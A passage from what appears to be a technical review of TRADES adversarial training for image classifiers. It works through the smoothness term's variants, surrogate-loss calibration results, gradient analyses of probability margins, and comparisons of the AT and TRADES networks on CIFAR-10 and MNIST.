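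| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 10.44 | 51.85 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 16.18 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 removes 13 points of boundary error and adds less than 2 points of natural error. Raising it from 3 to 5 removes 3 points of boundary error and adds 2 points of natural error, so the net benefit is much smaller. The trade-off is much milder on MNIST, where raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

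These results date from 2019, before AutoAttack, and PGD can overestimate the robustness of TRADES networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, repeating each setting with ten random seeds. With β = 3, one normal run had an accuracy of 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run with the same settings had 28.7% under PGD-10 but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

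Small values of β made this failure more likely. With the batch size and learning rate of the 2019 sweep, it occurred in all ten runs at β = 1, all ten at β = 3 and one of ten at β = 6. Li and colleagues report that it is less common on CIFAR-10. If it affected the sweep, it probably inflated the results for small β most, so the true benefit of raising β would be larger than it appears in the table.

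They attribute the failure to the smoothness term because the network can lower it by weakening the training attack instead of becoming smooth, as with adversarial logit pairing. In some passes through the data, the network was more accurate on the attacked training images than on the clean ones.

### Three versions of the smoothness term

The term in the theorem, the cross-entropy version and the KL term all measure how far an attack can move the output, but they reward different things when the attack leaves the output unchanged.

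Cross-entropy between two predictions splits into two parts:

L(p, p\*) = H(p) + KL(p‖p\*)

H(p) is the entropy of the clean prediction, −Σ p_i log p_i. It is zero when the network is certain and largest when the network assigns every class the same probability. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) point out in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* that the code published with TRADES uses the KL divergence, which leaves out H(p). Li and colleagues also write the method in this form.

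The table compares the three for a two-class network, where a score of f gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The theorem's term uses the logistic loss with λ = 1.

| Clean score | Attacked score | Theorem's term | Cross-entropy | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
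| 1 | −1 | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.46 |

The theorem's term depends on the product of the two scores, so it keeps falling as both move further from the boundary on the same side. Cross-entropy approaches zero only if the two predictions agree and are close to certain. The KL term is zero whenever they agree, even at scores of 0, where the network gives both classes equal probability.

The second and fourth rows show that the versions can rank two networks differently. If the clean score rises from 1 to 3 while the attacked score stays at 1, the logit margin grows on the clean image and stays the same on the attacked one. The theorem's term and the cross-entropy both fall, but the KL term rises from 0 to 0.17.

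None of the three uses the label, so each is low for a network that is confident in the same wrong answer before and after the attack. Only the loss on clean images corrects that error.

The choice also affects whether the theorem's argument still works. Its third step needs a term that can't be small when an attack changes the predicted class. The theorem's term is then at least 1, and cross-entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) for any number of classes, so dividing cross-entropy by ln 2 gives an upper bound on the boundary error. The KL term can be close to zero even when the prediction changes. For example, it is only 0.000008 if an attack moves the probability of the positive class from 0.501 to 0.499.

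The loss on clean images partly makes up for this. In a two-class problem, an attack that flips the prediction produces a KL divergence of at least ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the clean prediction. This minimum is 0.64 when the clean prediction gives its top class a probability of 0.99, but only 0.02 when that probability is 0.6. The KL term therefore strongly discourages flips only when the clean prediction is confident, and it relies on the clean loss to make predictions confident.

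Helland and VanHoudnos consider H(p) redundant, because the clean loss already pushes the network towards confident predictions. Leaving it out doesn't change the attack, since H(p) doesn't depend on the perturbed image. But using KL instead of the full cross-entropy does affect training, because it removes a reward for confidence, including confidence in wrong answers. With β = 6, that reward would have six times the weight of the clean loss.

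### Does a smoother output move the boundary away?

Zhang and colleagues say that the smoothness term pushes the decision boundary away from the data, which would enlarge the input-space margin. They treat this as another way of saying that the term makes the output smoother.

But a gentler slope increases the guaranteed distance to the boundary only if the logit margin doesn't shrink by as large a factor. The theorem's term rewards large scores directly, whereas with the KL term only the clean loss keeps the scores apart.

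Rewarding large scores doesn't guarantee a more distant boundary either. If no attack within the budget can flip an image, multiplying all scores by 10 reduces the theorem's term without moving the boundary. If an attack can flip the image, the same rescaling increases the term, so minimising it does favour moving the boundary.

When the smoothness term dominates the loss, the classifier gives every input the same label, so there is no decision boundary. Helland and VanHoudnos trained a CIFAR-10 network with β = 10,000, and it labelled every image "ship". Zhang and colleagues describe the same behaviour on the striped distribution, where the solution approaches the all-positive classifier as λ goes to zero.

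The TRADES paper's main evidence on distance comes from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The challenge scored each defence by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it, an estimate of the average input-space margin. The TRADES entry won against about 2,000 submissions, with an average 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. This result fits the claim but doesn't isolate the effect of the smoothness term, because competing entries can differ in many other ways. The attackers also saw only the predicted labels, so they may have missed smaller perturbations.

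### Orienting and smoothing

Helland and VanHoudnos compare AT and TRADES by approximating both for small perturbations. In AT, the loss at x + δ is roughly the clean loss plus δ · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image. The worst δ of size ε turns this into

clean loss + ε‖∇L‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The clean loss orients the decision boundary, meaning that it determines which inputs fall on which side. The other term is an input-gradient penalty, and it smooths the output.

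TRADES already has the clean loss as a separate term. Its KL term has no first-order part, because it is zero at the clean image and can't be negative. The leading part is

KL(p‖p\*) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It combines the gradients of all the classes' log-probabilities, weighted by how likely the network considers each class. The AT penalty involves only the true class's gradient, so Helland and VanHoudnos call the smoothing in TRADES stronger.

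With two classes, the formulas are simple enough to compare directly. Let s be the gradient of the score and p the probability of the true class.

| Method | Smoothing penalty for small ε |
|---|---|
| AT | ε (1 − p) ‖s‖\* |
| TRADES with the KL term | ½ β ε² p(1 − p) ‖s‖\*² |

AT penalises the slope most at images that the network gets badly wrong, where 1 − p is close to 1. TRADES penalises the slope most where the network's confidence is low and hardly at all where its confidence is high, whether or not the prediction is correct.

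Because of the factor p(1 − p), the KL term penalises the same slope less when the model is more confident. The factor is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.000045 at a score of 10, so an image with a score of 10 can have a slope 74 times steeper than one with a score of 0 for the same penalty.

Helland and VanHoudnos prove that a small enough Fisher penalty limits the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities. The same limit can't apply to the logits in general, although they state that it does. If an attack raises every logit by 1,000, the probabilities stay the same and the penalty is zero.

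They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with these penalties instead of attacks. The networks were more robust than undefended ones but less robust than those trained with AT or TRADES, and their clean accuracy was the lowest of the three groups. Training on attacks must have some effect that these penalties don't. One likely reason is that the approximation is accurate only very close to each image, while attacks can alter the image by as much as 8/255.

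### Does a low loss guarantee a low robust error?

For ordinary classification, minimising a suitable convex surrogate also minimises the number of mistakes. Several researchers have asked whether this still holds under attack, but most study the worst-case surrogate that AT uses, max φ(f(x′)y), rather than the sum that TRADES uses.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error when the classifier is linear. If both labels are about equally likely for some input, a convex loss favours a score near zero, because a confident score would incur a large loss half the time. But such a score places the input close to the boundary, where an attacker can flip its predicted label. In their illustration, 10.4% of the points lie within the attack budget of the boundary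 after training with a convex hinge loss, compared with 1.2% after training with a non-convex loss that penalises scores near zero.

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extends the negative result to neural networks trained on worst-case convex losses, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves it for both linear models and unrestricted functions. Calibration is defined separately for each input, and under attack it does not guarantee that minimising the average loss minimises the robust error. Bao and colleagues first claimed that calibration was sufficient, but withdrew the claim in the corrigendum.

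Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settle the question for classifiers of any form. Minimising the worst-case surrogate minimises the robust error for every distribution if and only if some α satisfies

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0)

When the two labels are equally likely, a nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss satisfies this condition.

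In their counterexample, inputs of both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any input to any other point of the ball. The best possible robust error is 1/2, which a constant answer achieves. Suppose a function is 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, its worst-case loss approaches φ(0), the lowest possible value for a convex loss. But the attacker can always move an input to a point with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1 for every n.

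The versions of TRADES give different results on the same example. With the KL term, the clean loss approaches its minimum of ln 2 and the KL term approaches 0, so the total approaches its lowest possible value even though every input remains open to attack. With the theorem's term, logistic loss and λ = 1, the total approaches 2. A constant score of 1 gives a lower total, 1.63, and has the best possible robust error. With the full cross-entropy, a confident constant answer also gives a lower total when β is above 1. Unlike the KL term, these two terms reward confidence, and in this example that reward rules out the bad solution.

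Such examples may matter little for real images. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that they are unusual. If the data have a probability density, a standard convex loss fails only when some optimal robust classifiers differ meaningfully from each other. Bao and colleagues likewise find that convex losses can be calibrated when no input is almost equally likely to have either label.

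When the classes are at least 2ε apart, the guarantee is especially simple:

robust error ≤ (average worst-case loss) / φ(0)

If an attack succeeds, the loss at the attacked input is at least φ(0), so the average loss limits how often attacks can succeed. For cross-entropy, φ(0) is ln 2, and the same argument works for any number of classes. An average worst-case loss of 0.1 would guarantee a robust error of at most 14.4%.

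CIFAR-10 images appear to meet the separation condition, according to measurements by Yang and colleagues. A network with a low enough worst-case loss on new images would then be robust, even though the loss is convex. Current networks don't reach a loss that low. The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard still fails on about a quarter of test images, so its average worst-case loss is at least 0.17.

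A different loss may still be easier to train well. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives smooth adversarial losses from a family that includes cross-entropy, with guarantees that account for the kind of network being trained. Zhong reports that these losses gave higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES in every setting tested.

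## Does the KL term push the margin down?

The KL term doesn't reward confident predictions, and Kim and colleagues argue that lowering it also reduces the probability margin, M(x). They support this with two propositions about gradients, one for two classes and one for any number. Both describe how the term changes the prediction on the clean image but leave out how it changes the prediction on the attacked image. The same weights produce both predictions, so the two changes can't be separated in practice.

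### The proof for two classes

Let p be the true class's probability on the clean image and p\* its probability on the attacked one. The KL term is then

KL = p log(p/p\*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p\*))

A training step changes the weights and, through them, both probabilities. By the chain rule, the term's gradient with respect to the weights is

∇KL = [log(p/p\*) − log((1 − p)/(1 − p\*))] ∇p + [(1 − p)/(1 − p\*) − p/p\*] ∇p\*

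With two classes, M(x) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so ∇p is half of ∇M(x). Kim and colleagues substitute this and call everything that involves ∇p\* a remainder, c. The result is their Proposition 1:

∇KL = ½ [log(p/p\*) − log((1 − p)/(1 − p\*))] ∇M(x) + c

They assume that the attack lowers the true class's probability, so p is larger than p\* and the bracket is positive. Gradient descent moves the weights along −∇KL, which therefore contains a negative multiple of ∇M(x), and this part of the step reduces the margin.

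If the other class has a logit of 0, the true class's logit is z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is also the logit margin. The bracket is then the gap g = z − z\* between the clean and attacked logits. If an attack lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the logit falls from 2.20 to 0.41 and g is 1.79.

When two predictions disagree, training can bring them together by raising the worse one or lowering the better one, and the gradient of the KL term does both.

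### More than two classes

For any number of classes, write the term as Σ p_i log p_i − Σ p_i log p\*_i and let α_i = p_i/p\*_i. Differentiating gives

∇KL = Σ (log α_i) ∇p_i + Σ ∇p_i − Σ α_i ∇p\*_i

The middle sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The last sum is the remainder c.

Proposition 2 assumes that the attack lowers the probability of the true class y and raises that of t, the most probable wrong class on the attacked image. Then log α_y is positive and log α_t is negative, so the first sum makes gradient descent lower p_y and raise p_t. Kim and colleagues conclude that the KL term reduces the margin.

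They checked the assumption on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with TRADES at a budget of 8/255. After a PGD-50 attack, log α_y was positive and log α_t was negative for every test image.

The assumption may still fail during training, because the TRADES attack maximises the KL divergence without regard to the label. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.3 on a clean image, so it misclassifies the image. Raising the true class's logit by 1.25 produces a divergence of 0.18, while lowering it by the same amount produces 0.13. An attack that could do either would therefore make the true class more likely. The clean part of the gradient then raises p and increases the margin. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the attack lowers the true class's logit and the assumption holds.

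There is also a mismatch between t and the margin. M(x) compares the true class with the runner-up on the clean image, but Proposition 2 takes t from the attacked image. In their 2021 preprint, Kim and colleagues had taken it from the clean image. The difference matters if the attack promotes a class that wasn't the closest rival, as in this example:

| Class | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Push on the clean logit |
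|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true class) | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.139 |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.384 |
| Ship | 0.15 | 0.50 | +0.245 |

The last column is −p_i(log α_i − KL). The underlying formula appears in *STEPS* (2026), which uses KL divergences to train language models. Both assumptions of Proposition 2 hold here, since the attack makes "cat" less likely and "ship" more likely. But the clean part of the gradient raises "cat" and lowers "dog", which increases the margin between them, so the proposition's conclusion isn't true in general. The example is contrived, and when an attack strengthens the closest rival, the KL term will usually push the margin down, as Kim and colleagues describe.

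### The part of the gradient inside c

The clean-side gradient is the part that passes through the prediction on the clean image, and the adversarial-side gradient is the part that passes through the prediction on the attacked one. In the two-class case, a step of gradient descent on the KL term has two effects:

- The clean side lowers z at a rate of g·p(1 − p).
- The adversarial side raises z\* at a rate of p − p\*.

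The factor p(1 − p) is the rate at which the probability changes with the logit. It is close to zero when a prediction is very confident, so the clean side has little effect on such a prediction unless the gap is large.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues derive both sides for any number of classes in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2025), which extends *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023). They prove that the KL term has exactly the same gradients as the sum of two losses. One is a weighted squared difference between logit gaps, which changes only the clean prediction. The other is a cross-entropy that treats the clean prediction as a fixed soft label and changes only the attacked one. To test the equivalence, they trained on CIFAR-100 with the two losses in place of the KL term. Accuracy was 62.54% on clean images and 30.20% under AutoAttack, compared with 62.87% and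 30.29% with the KL term.

Researchers disagree about whether the clean side is useful. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) split a similar loss on a network's internal features into its two sides. They call the adversarial side "purification" because it moves the attacked features towards the clean ones, and the clean side "corruption" because it moves the clean features towards the attacked ones. Cui and colleagues regard the two sides as complementary and argue that removing either one weakens the match between the predictions.

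Both descriptions are partly true. In the example where an attack lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the clean side lowers z at a rate of 0.161 and the adversarial side raises z\* at a rate of 0.300. The clean side therefore accounts for about a third of the rate at which the gap between z and z\* closes, but it does so by making the network less sure of a correct answer.

### Does the clean logit actually fall?

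The net effect depends on how a change that raises z\* affects z. Kim and colleagues leave this open in their propositions, because c contains the whole adversarial side. The worked cases from here on are new calculations from the formulas above, not results from their paper.

The calculation is easy at two extremes, when the network can change each logit without affecting the other and when every change moves both logits by the same amount. In the second case, the two rates add. The table shows both cases for one image whose prediction stays the same under attack and one whose prediction changes. It uses β = 6, which Teymourian and colleagues give as the recommended TRADES setting for CIFAR-10. Positive numbers favour the true class.

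| Rate of change | Survives: p = 0.9, p\* = 0.6 | Flips: p = 0.7, p\* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean side of the KL term, on z | −0.161 | −0.796 |
| Adversarial side of the KL term, on z\* | +0.300 | +0.650 |
| Clean cross-entropy, on z | +0.100 | +0.300 |
| Whole loss, on z, if the logits move independently | −0.868 | −4.478 |
| Whole loss, on both, if the logits move together | +0.932 | −0.578 |

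If the clean and attacked logits move independently, the clean logit falls for both images, as the propositions suggest. If they move together, the surviving image gains margin, because the push on its attacked logit also raises its clean one. The flipped image still loses margin, because the downward push on its clean logit is stronger than the upward push on its attacked logit.

This difference between the images follows a general rule for logits that move together. Considering the KL term alone, and assuming that the attack lowers p:

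- If the network is right both before and after the attack, both logits rise.
- If the network was already wrong, both logits fall.
- If the attack flips a correct answer, the result depends on how far p\* falls. With p = 0.7, both logits fall only if p\* is below about 0.14. With p = 0.9, p\* must be below about 0.0004.

A real network doesn't have to match either extreme. To first order, a small training step on one image changes its clean logit in proportion to

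(1 − p) − β g p(1 − p) + κ β(p − p\*)

where κ measures how much a change meant for z\* also affects z. Formally, κ = (∇z · ∇z\*)/‖∇z‖². It is 0 if the two logits are independent and 1 if they move together. With β = 6, the surviving image gains margin if κ is above 0.48. The flipped image gains margin only if κ is above 1.15, which requires the attacked logit to be more sensitive to the weights than the clean one.

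The propositions therefore prove that the clean side pulls against the margin, at least for two classes when the attack lowers p. They don't prove that the KL term reduces the margin overall, because they don't cover κ. Kim and colleagues also measured gradients in a trained network, and these include both sides.

We can calculate κ exactly for a linear classifier. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 gives the point (2, 1) a score of 3. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 moves the point to (1.8, 1.2) and lowers the score to 1.6. κ is 0.97 because the two points are so close.

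One step of size 0.1 on the KL term alone changes the clean score by −0.038 through the clean side and by +0.070 through the adversarial side. The score rises to 3.03 while the slope stays almost exactly 7, so the distance to the decision boundary grows from 0.429 to 0.433. In this example, reducing the KL term increases all three margins.

Deep networks may behave differently. Small changes to an image can greatly alter their outputs, so the clean and attacked logits may depend on the weights in less similar ways. Other images in the batch also change the same weights. Still, the linear example shows that the margin can grow despite a clean-side pull.

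### How long does the pull last?

Even if the logits were independent, the loss of margin could be temporary. The KL term's pull on the clean logit is proportional to the gap g, which shrinks as the attacked logit rises. If we follow the surviving image's logits through many small training steps with β = 6, p first falls from 0.90 to about 0.84 while p\* rises from 0.60 to about 0.81. By then the gap is so small that the clean cross-entropy outweighs the pull, and both probabilities rise towards 1.

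This calculation assumes the attack stays the same. In real training, PGD searches for a new perturbation at every step and may reopen the gap. The pull on the clean prediction lasts only as long as PGD can keep reopening the gap, which depends on how smooth the network can become.

For independent logits, the clean logit z falls whenever βgp is greater than 1. With β = 6 and a confident prediction, a gap g of about 0.17 is enough. At the start of training, the clean cross-entropy outweighs the KL term, because p is near 0.5 in a two-class problem and the network's outputs barely respond to the image. If an attack lowers p from 0.50 to 0.48, the cross-entropy pushes z up at a rate of 0.50, while the clean side of the KL term, multiplied by β, pushes it down at 0.12. This fits the finding in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) that the clean cross-entropy dominates the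 TRADES gradient in the early epochs.

### Does a larger budget make the conflict worse?

Kim and colleagues argue that it does, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, then for the classes y and t,

max over x′ within ε₁ of |log(p_i(x)/p_i(x′))| ≤ max over x′ within ε₂ of |log(p_i(x)/p_i(x′))|

They combine this with Proposition 2, in which the size of log α_i sets the strength of the pull. The absolute values, missing from the preprint by Kim and colleagues, are needed because log α_t is negative. The effect is visible on their TRADES network, where attacks at 16/255 tend to move both log ratios further from zero than attacks at 8/255.

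The inequality is true, but it is not enough to support the argument. It allows a different worst-case image for each class, whereas training uses a single x\* that maximises the KL divergence over all classes together. It also compares two budgets for the same network, but training with a larger budget produces a different network, which may be smoother and have a smaller gap.

The two-class formulas give better support for the claim. As the attack gets stronger, the clean side of the KL term keeps growing, but the adversarial side can't exceed p. The table shows this for an image with p = 0.7:

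| p\* after the attack | Rate at which the clean side lowers z | Rate at which the adversarial side raises z\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.178 | 0.200 |
| 0.30 | 0.356 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| 0.01 | 1.143 | 0.690 |

The adversarial side is slightly stronger for weak attacks, but the clean side is stronger once an attack makes the network confidently wrong. The margin then shrinks, even if the logits move together and only the KL term is applied. A larger budget therefore worsens the conflict if it produces many such attacks.

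Kim and colleagues attribute TRADES's failure on MNIST at large budgets to the same conflict. They trained networks with budgets from 0.2 to 0.45, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At budgets of 0.4 and above, TRADES networks classified clean images well but were not robust, even with β reduced to 1. At 0.45, clean accuracy was 99.42%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.53%.

This is weak evidence that the KL term suppresses the margin. More than 99% of clean test images still had a positive margin, and Kim and colleagues say that training lowered the clean loss but not the KL term. A conflict between the two could explain that result, but it would have hurt smoothness rather than the margin.

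### Lower confidence without a change in decisions

The KL term can also reduce the probability margin without moving the decision boundary. The table shows how multiplying all of the network's logits by the same number changes the two probabilities, the KL term and the whole loss (with β = 6) for the image whose prediction survives the attack.

| Multiplier | p | p\* | KL term | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
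| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.016 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.085 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.226 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.312 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.88 | 0.124 | 0.74 |

The multiplier doesn't change any decisions, so all five networks have the same input-space margins and true robust accuracy. But as the multiplier increases, the KL term rises and then falls, because the two probabilities are close when both are near 0.5 and when both are near 1.

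If training could change only the multiplier, the result would depend on the multiplier's starting value. Starting from 1, gradient descent would reduce it to about 0.2, where the loss has a local minimum, and the image's probability margin would fall from 0.80 to about 0.22. Starting from any value above about 1.8, the multiplier would grow without limit, and the probability margin would approach 1.

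The outcome for a whole dataset would depend on the mix of images, since a large multiplier raises the KL term for images whose predicted class the attack changes. But the single-image example shows that a smaller probability margin after TRADES training needn't mean the decision boundary has moved closer.

### Cross-entropy in place of KL

The cross-entropy version of the smoothness term also includes H(p), the entropy of the clean prediction. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) writes TRADES in this form and separates its gradient into two parts by freezing one prediction at a time. The adversarial side is the same as before, but the clean side now changes z at a rate of

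z\* · p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the sign of z\* determines whether the clean side raises or lowers z. It raises z when the attack fails to flip the prediction to the wrong class, because z\* is then positive, and lowers z when the attack succeeds and z\* is negative.

| Clean-side effect on z | Survives: p = 0.9, p\* = 0.6 | Flips: p = 0.7, p\* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| KL term | −0.161 | −0.796 |
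| Cross-entropy between the predictions | +0.036 | −0.618 |

For the surviving image, the pull against the margin comes entirely from subtracting H(p) from the cross-entropy to get the KL term. With β = 6 and independent logits, its clean logit rises at a rate of 0.319 under the cross-entropy version but falls at 0.868 under the KL version. The flipped image keeps more than three quarters of its clean-side pull under the cross-entropy version. If its logits move together, however, the adversarial side slightly outweighs that pull (0.650 against 0.618), so both logits rise.

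## Do trained networks show a smaller margin, and which margin is it?

Probability margins on CIFAR-10 are smaller after TRADES than after AT. Kim and colleagues trained a large convolutional network, WRN-28-10, with each method at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and attacked all 10,000 test images with PGD-50. The two networks had similar robust accuracy, at 53.94% for AT and 52.98% for TRADES. Many of the AT network's margins were close to 1, while few of the TRADES network's were. The TRADES network was also smoother, with a lower KL divergence between its predictions on clean and attacked images. The same differences appeared with other random starting weights and training settings.

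The TRADES network's higher error rate explains a little of the difference, because a misclassified image has a negative margin. It misclassified 17.8% of clean images, compared with about 14.5% for the AT network. But an image's margin can fall by at most 2, from 1 to −1, so misclassifying an extra 3.3% of images lowers the average by at most 0.07, which is too little to explain why so few of the TRADES margins were near 1.

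On MNIST the difference almost disappears. At a budget of 0.35, the largest at which AT still worked, the average margin was 0.948 for AT and 0.939 for TRADES, and the average KL divergence was 0.674 for AT and 0.656 for TRADES. Both methods classify nearly all clean MNIST images confidently, which leaves little room for a gap even if large budgets make the conflict worse.

### What the gradients show

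AT and TRADES have entirely different losses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the KL term. To isolate it, Kim and colleagues computed the gradients of the clean loss, the KL term and the probability margin with respect to the weights at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) of TRADES training. The inner product of a loss term's gradient with the margin's gradient shows how a small training step on that term would change the margin. A step on the clean loss would have raised the margin, and a step on the KL term would have lowered it.

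This is stronger evidence than the propositions, because the measured gradient of the KL term includes the contribution from the attacked prediction. It shows that the push on the attacked prediction does not always cancel the pull on the clean one. But the margin can still grow during training, since the clean loss pushes it up, and the TRADES network ended with positive margins on about 82% of clean test images.

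The measurement also doesn't show which images lose margin. In the two-class formulas, the KL term alone lowers the clean logit of the image that stays correctly classified under attack (p = 0.9, p\* = 0.6) only if κ, the influence of the attacked logit's push on the clean logit, is below 0.54. For the image whose prediction flips (p = 0.7, p\* = 0.05), it lowers the clean logit whenever κ is below 1.22, and the clean-side pull is about five times stronger. The total could therefore be negative because of the images that the attack flips, even if the margins of the robust images grow.

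Smaller logits alone can lower both the KL term and the probability margin, so a negative inner product does not mean that the decision boundary has moved. The growth of the log ratios between 8/255 and 16/255 is also weak evidence of a conflict, because a stronger attack would change the predictions more even without one.

### Failures at large budgets

On MNIST, TRADES keeps its clean accuracy but loses its robustness at training budgets of 0.4 and above, whereas AT fails completely above 0.35. At 0.45, the AT network's accuracy is 11.35% with or without an attack, the same as labelling every test image "1" would give. Kim and colleagues saw the same two kinds of failure on CIFAR-10.

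Kim and colleagues attribute the AT failures to poor convergence. A conflict between the KL term and the margin can't explain them, because AT has no KL term. Of the methods they compared, AT had the smallest gradients relative to its loss in the first 2,000 batches, which makes it harder to leave a poor starting region. TRADES starts more easily. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, its gradients are relatively stable early on because the clean loss dominates them. But this easy start may teach the network features that a large attack can erase, and the network would then have to unlearn them.

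A robust solution exists for most of MNIST. Most pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1), so an attacker with a budget of 0.45 can raise a black pixel only to 0.45 and lower a white one only to 0.55. A network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo most of the attack. Such a network could have both a low clean loss and a low KL term, so the two needn't conflict at the solution. They can conflict only during training, before the network reaches it, which would make the conflict one possible cause of optimisation difficulty rather than a separate explanation.

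On CIFAR-10, results at large budgets depend heavily on the training method. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 for networks that Kim and colleagues trained at that budget.

| Learning-rate schedule | AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, 30 epochs | 24.24 | 14.63 |
| Step-wise, at the end of training | 16.15 | 18.68 |
| Step-wise, best checkpoint | 24.23 | 21.86 |

Unstable training seems at least as good an explanation for the TRADES results as a smaller margin. A conflict between two loss terms doesn't by itself explain why TRADES is almost 10 points behind with one schedule and ahead with another. At the end of the step-wise schedule, the TRADES results also had a standard deviation of 4.65 points over three runs, compared with 0.11 for AT. With the cyclic schedule, the TRADES network's accuracy was 24.52% under PGD-50 but only 14.63% under AutoAttack, which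 resembles the failure Li and colleagues found, where TRADES weakens its own training attack.

### Lower confidence or a closer boundary?

The AT and TRADES networks differ in the same way as a network and an equally robust copy of it with smaller logits. We therefore need to check whether TRADES networks have smaller logits.

Logit size clearly differs between robust and ordinary networks. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network had much smaller logit margins, with many close to zero and few above 5. Yet it classified 41.5% of test images correctly under the first two attacks in AutoAttack, while the ordinary network classified none.

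Within the AT network, however, images with larger logit margins were more robust. So a larger logit margin can indicate which images are more robust in one network, even though it can mislead when used to compare networks. Seguin and colleagues didn't test TRADES.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They trained the same architecture with AT and with TRADES, then estimated each CIFAR-10 test image's distance to the decision boundary using FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They wanted to know whether logit margins could identify vulnerable images without an attack. For each network, they found the logit margin that 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary fell below.

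| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 81.85 | 80.72 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 36.91 | 42.23 |
| Logit margin below which 95% of vulnerable images fall | 11.04 | 4.11 |
| Rank correlation of logit margin with distance | 0.75 | 0.74 |

An image with a logit margin of 6 is probably safe in the TRADES network but may well be vulnerable in the AT network. The networks' logit scales differ by a factor of about 2.7 at this distance, and the network with the smaller scale is more robust. Within each network, a rank correlation of about 0.75 means that the image with the larger logit margin is also farther from the boundary in about 87% of pairs, but this does not hold when the two images are compared across networks.

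The factor of 2.7 may be unusually large. The AT network's accuracy under AutoAttack is low for this method, possibly because the network was trained past its best point. Seguin and colleagues found that an AT network's logits on training images grow late in training. Still, the threshold varies widely among robust networks. Another ResNet-18 that Ngnawé and colleagues tested had a threshold of only 1.20 and an accuracy of 51.06% under AutoAttack.

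A network with smaller logit margins can keep its decision boundary equally far from the inputs if its logits change more slowly with the input. Yang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since their TRADES network with β = 6 had half the average Lipschitz constant of their AT network.

Logit margin correlated least with distance in the networks trained with MMA (0.28) and DyART (0.43). Logit margin is therefore a particularly poor way to judge these methods, which are designed to increase the input-space margin.

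### Neural collapse under AT but not TRADES

The two kinds of network also differ in ways that a change of scale can't explain. When ordinary training continues long after a network fits all its training images, the network often reaches a state called neural collapse. The features in its last hidden layer cluster tightly around their class average, and the class averages spread out evenly. With ten classes, the directions from the overall average to any two class averages are about 96 degrees apart.

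Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. With adversarial training (AT), the features collapsed for both clean and attacked training images, and each class's average feature pointed in the same direction for both sets. With TRADES and β = 6, the measures of collapse stayed about ten times higher, and the class averages never became evenly spaced. Multiplying the TRADES network's features by a constant wouldn't make them match the AT network's, because scaling doesn't change angles.

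We can't use neural collapse to infer how far an image is from the boundary. Su and colleagues conclude that it isn't necessary for robust classification, since TRADES networks are robust without it. It also doesn't hold on test images, which Kim and colleagues used to measure margins.

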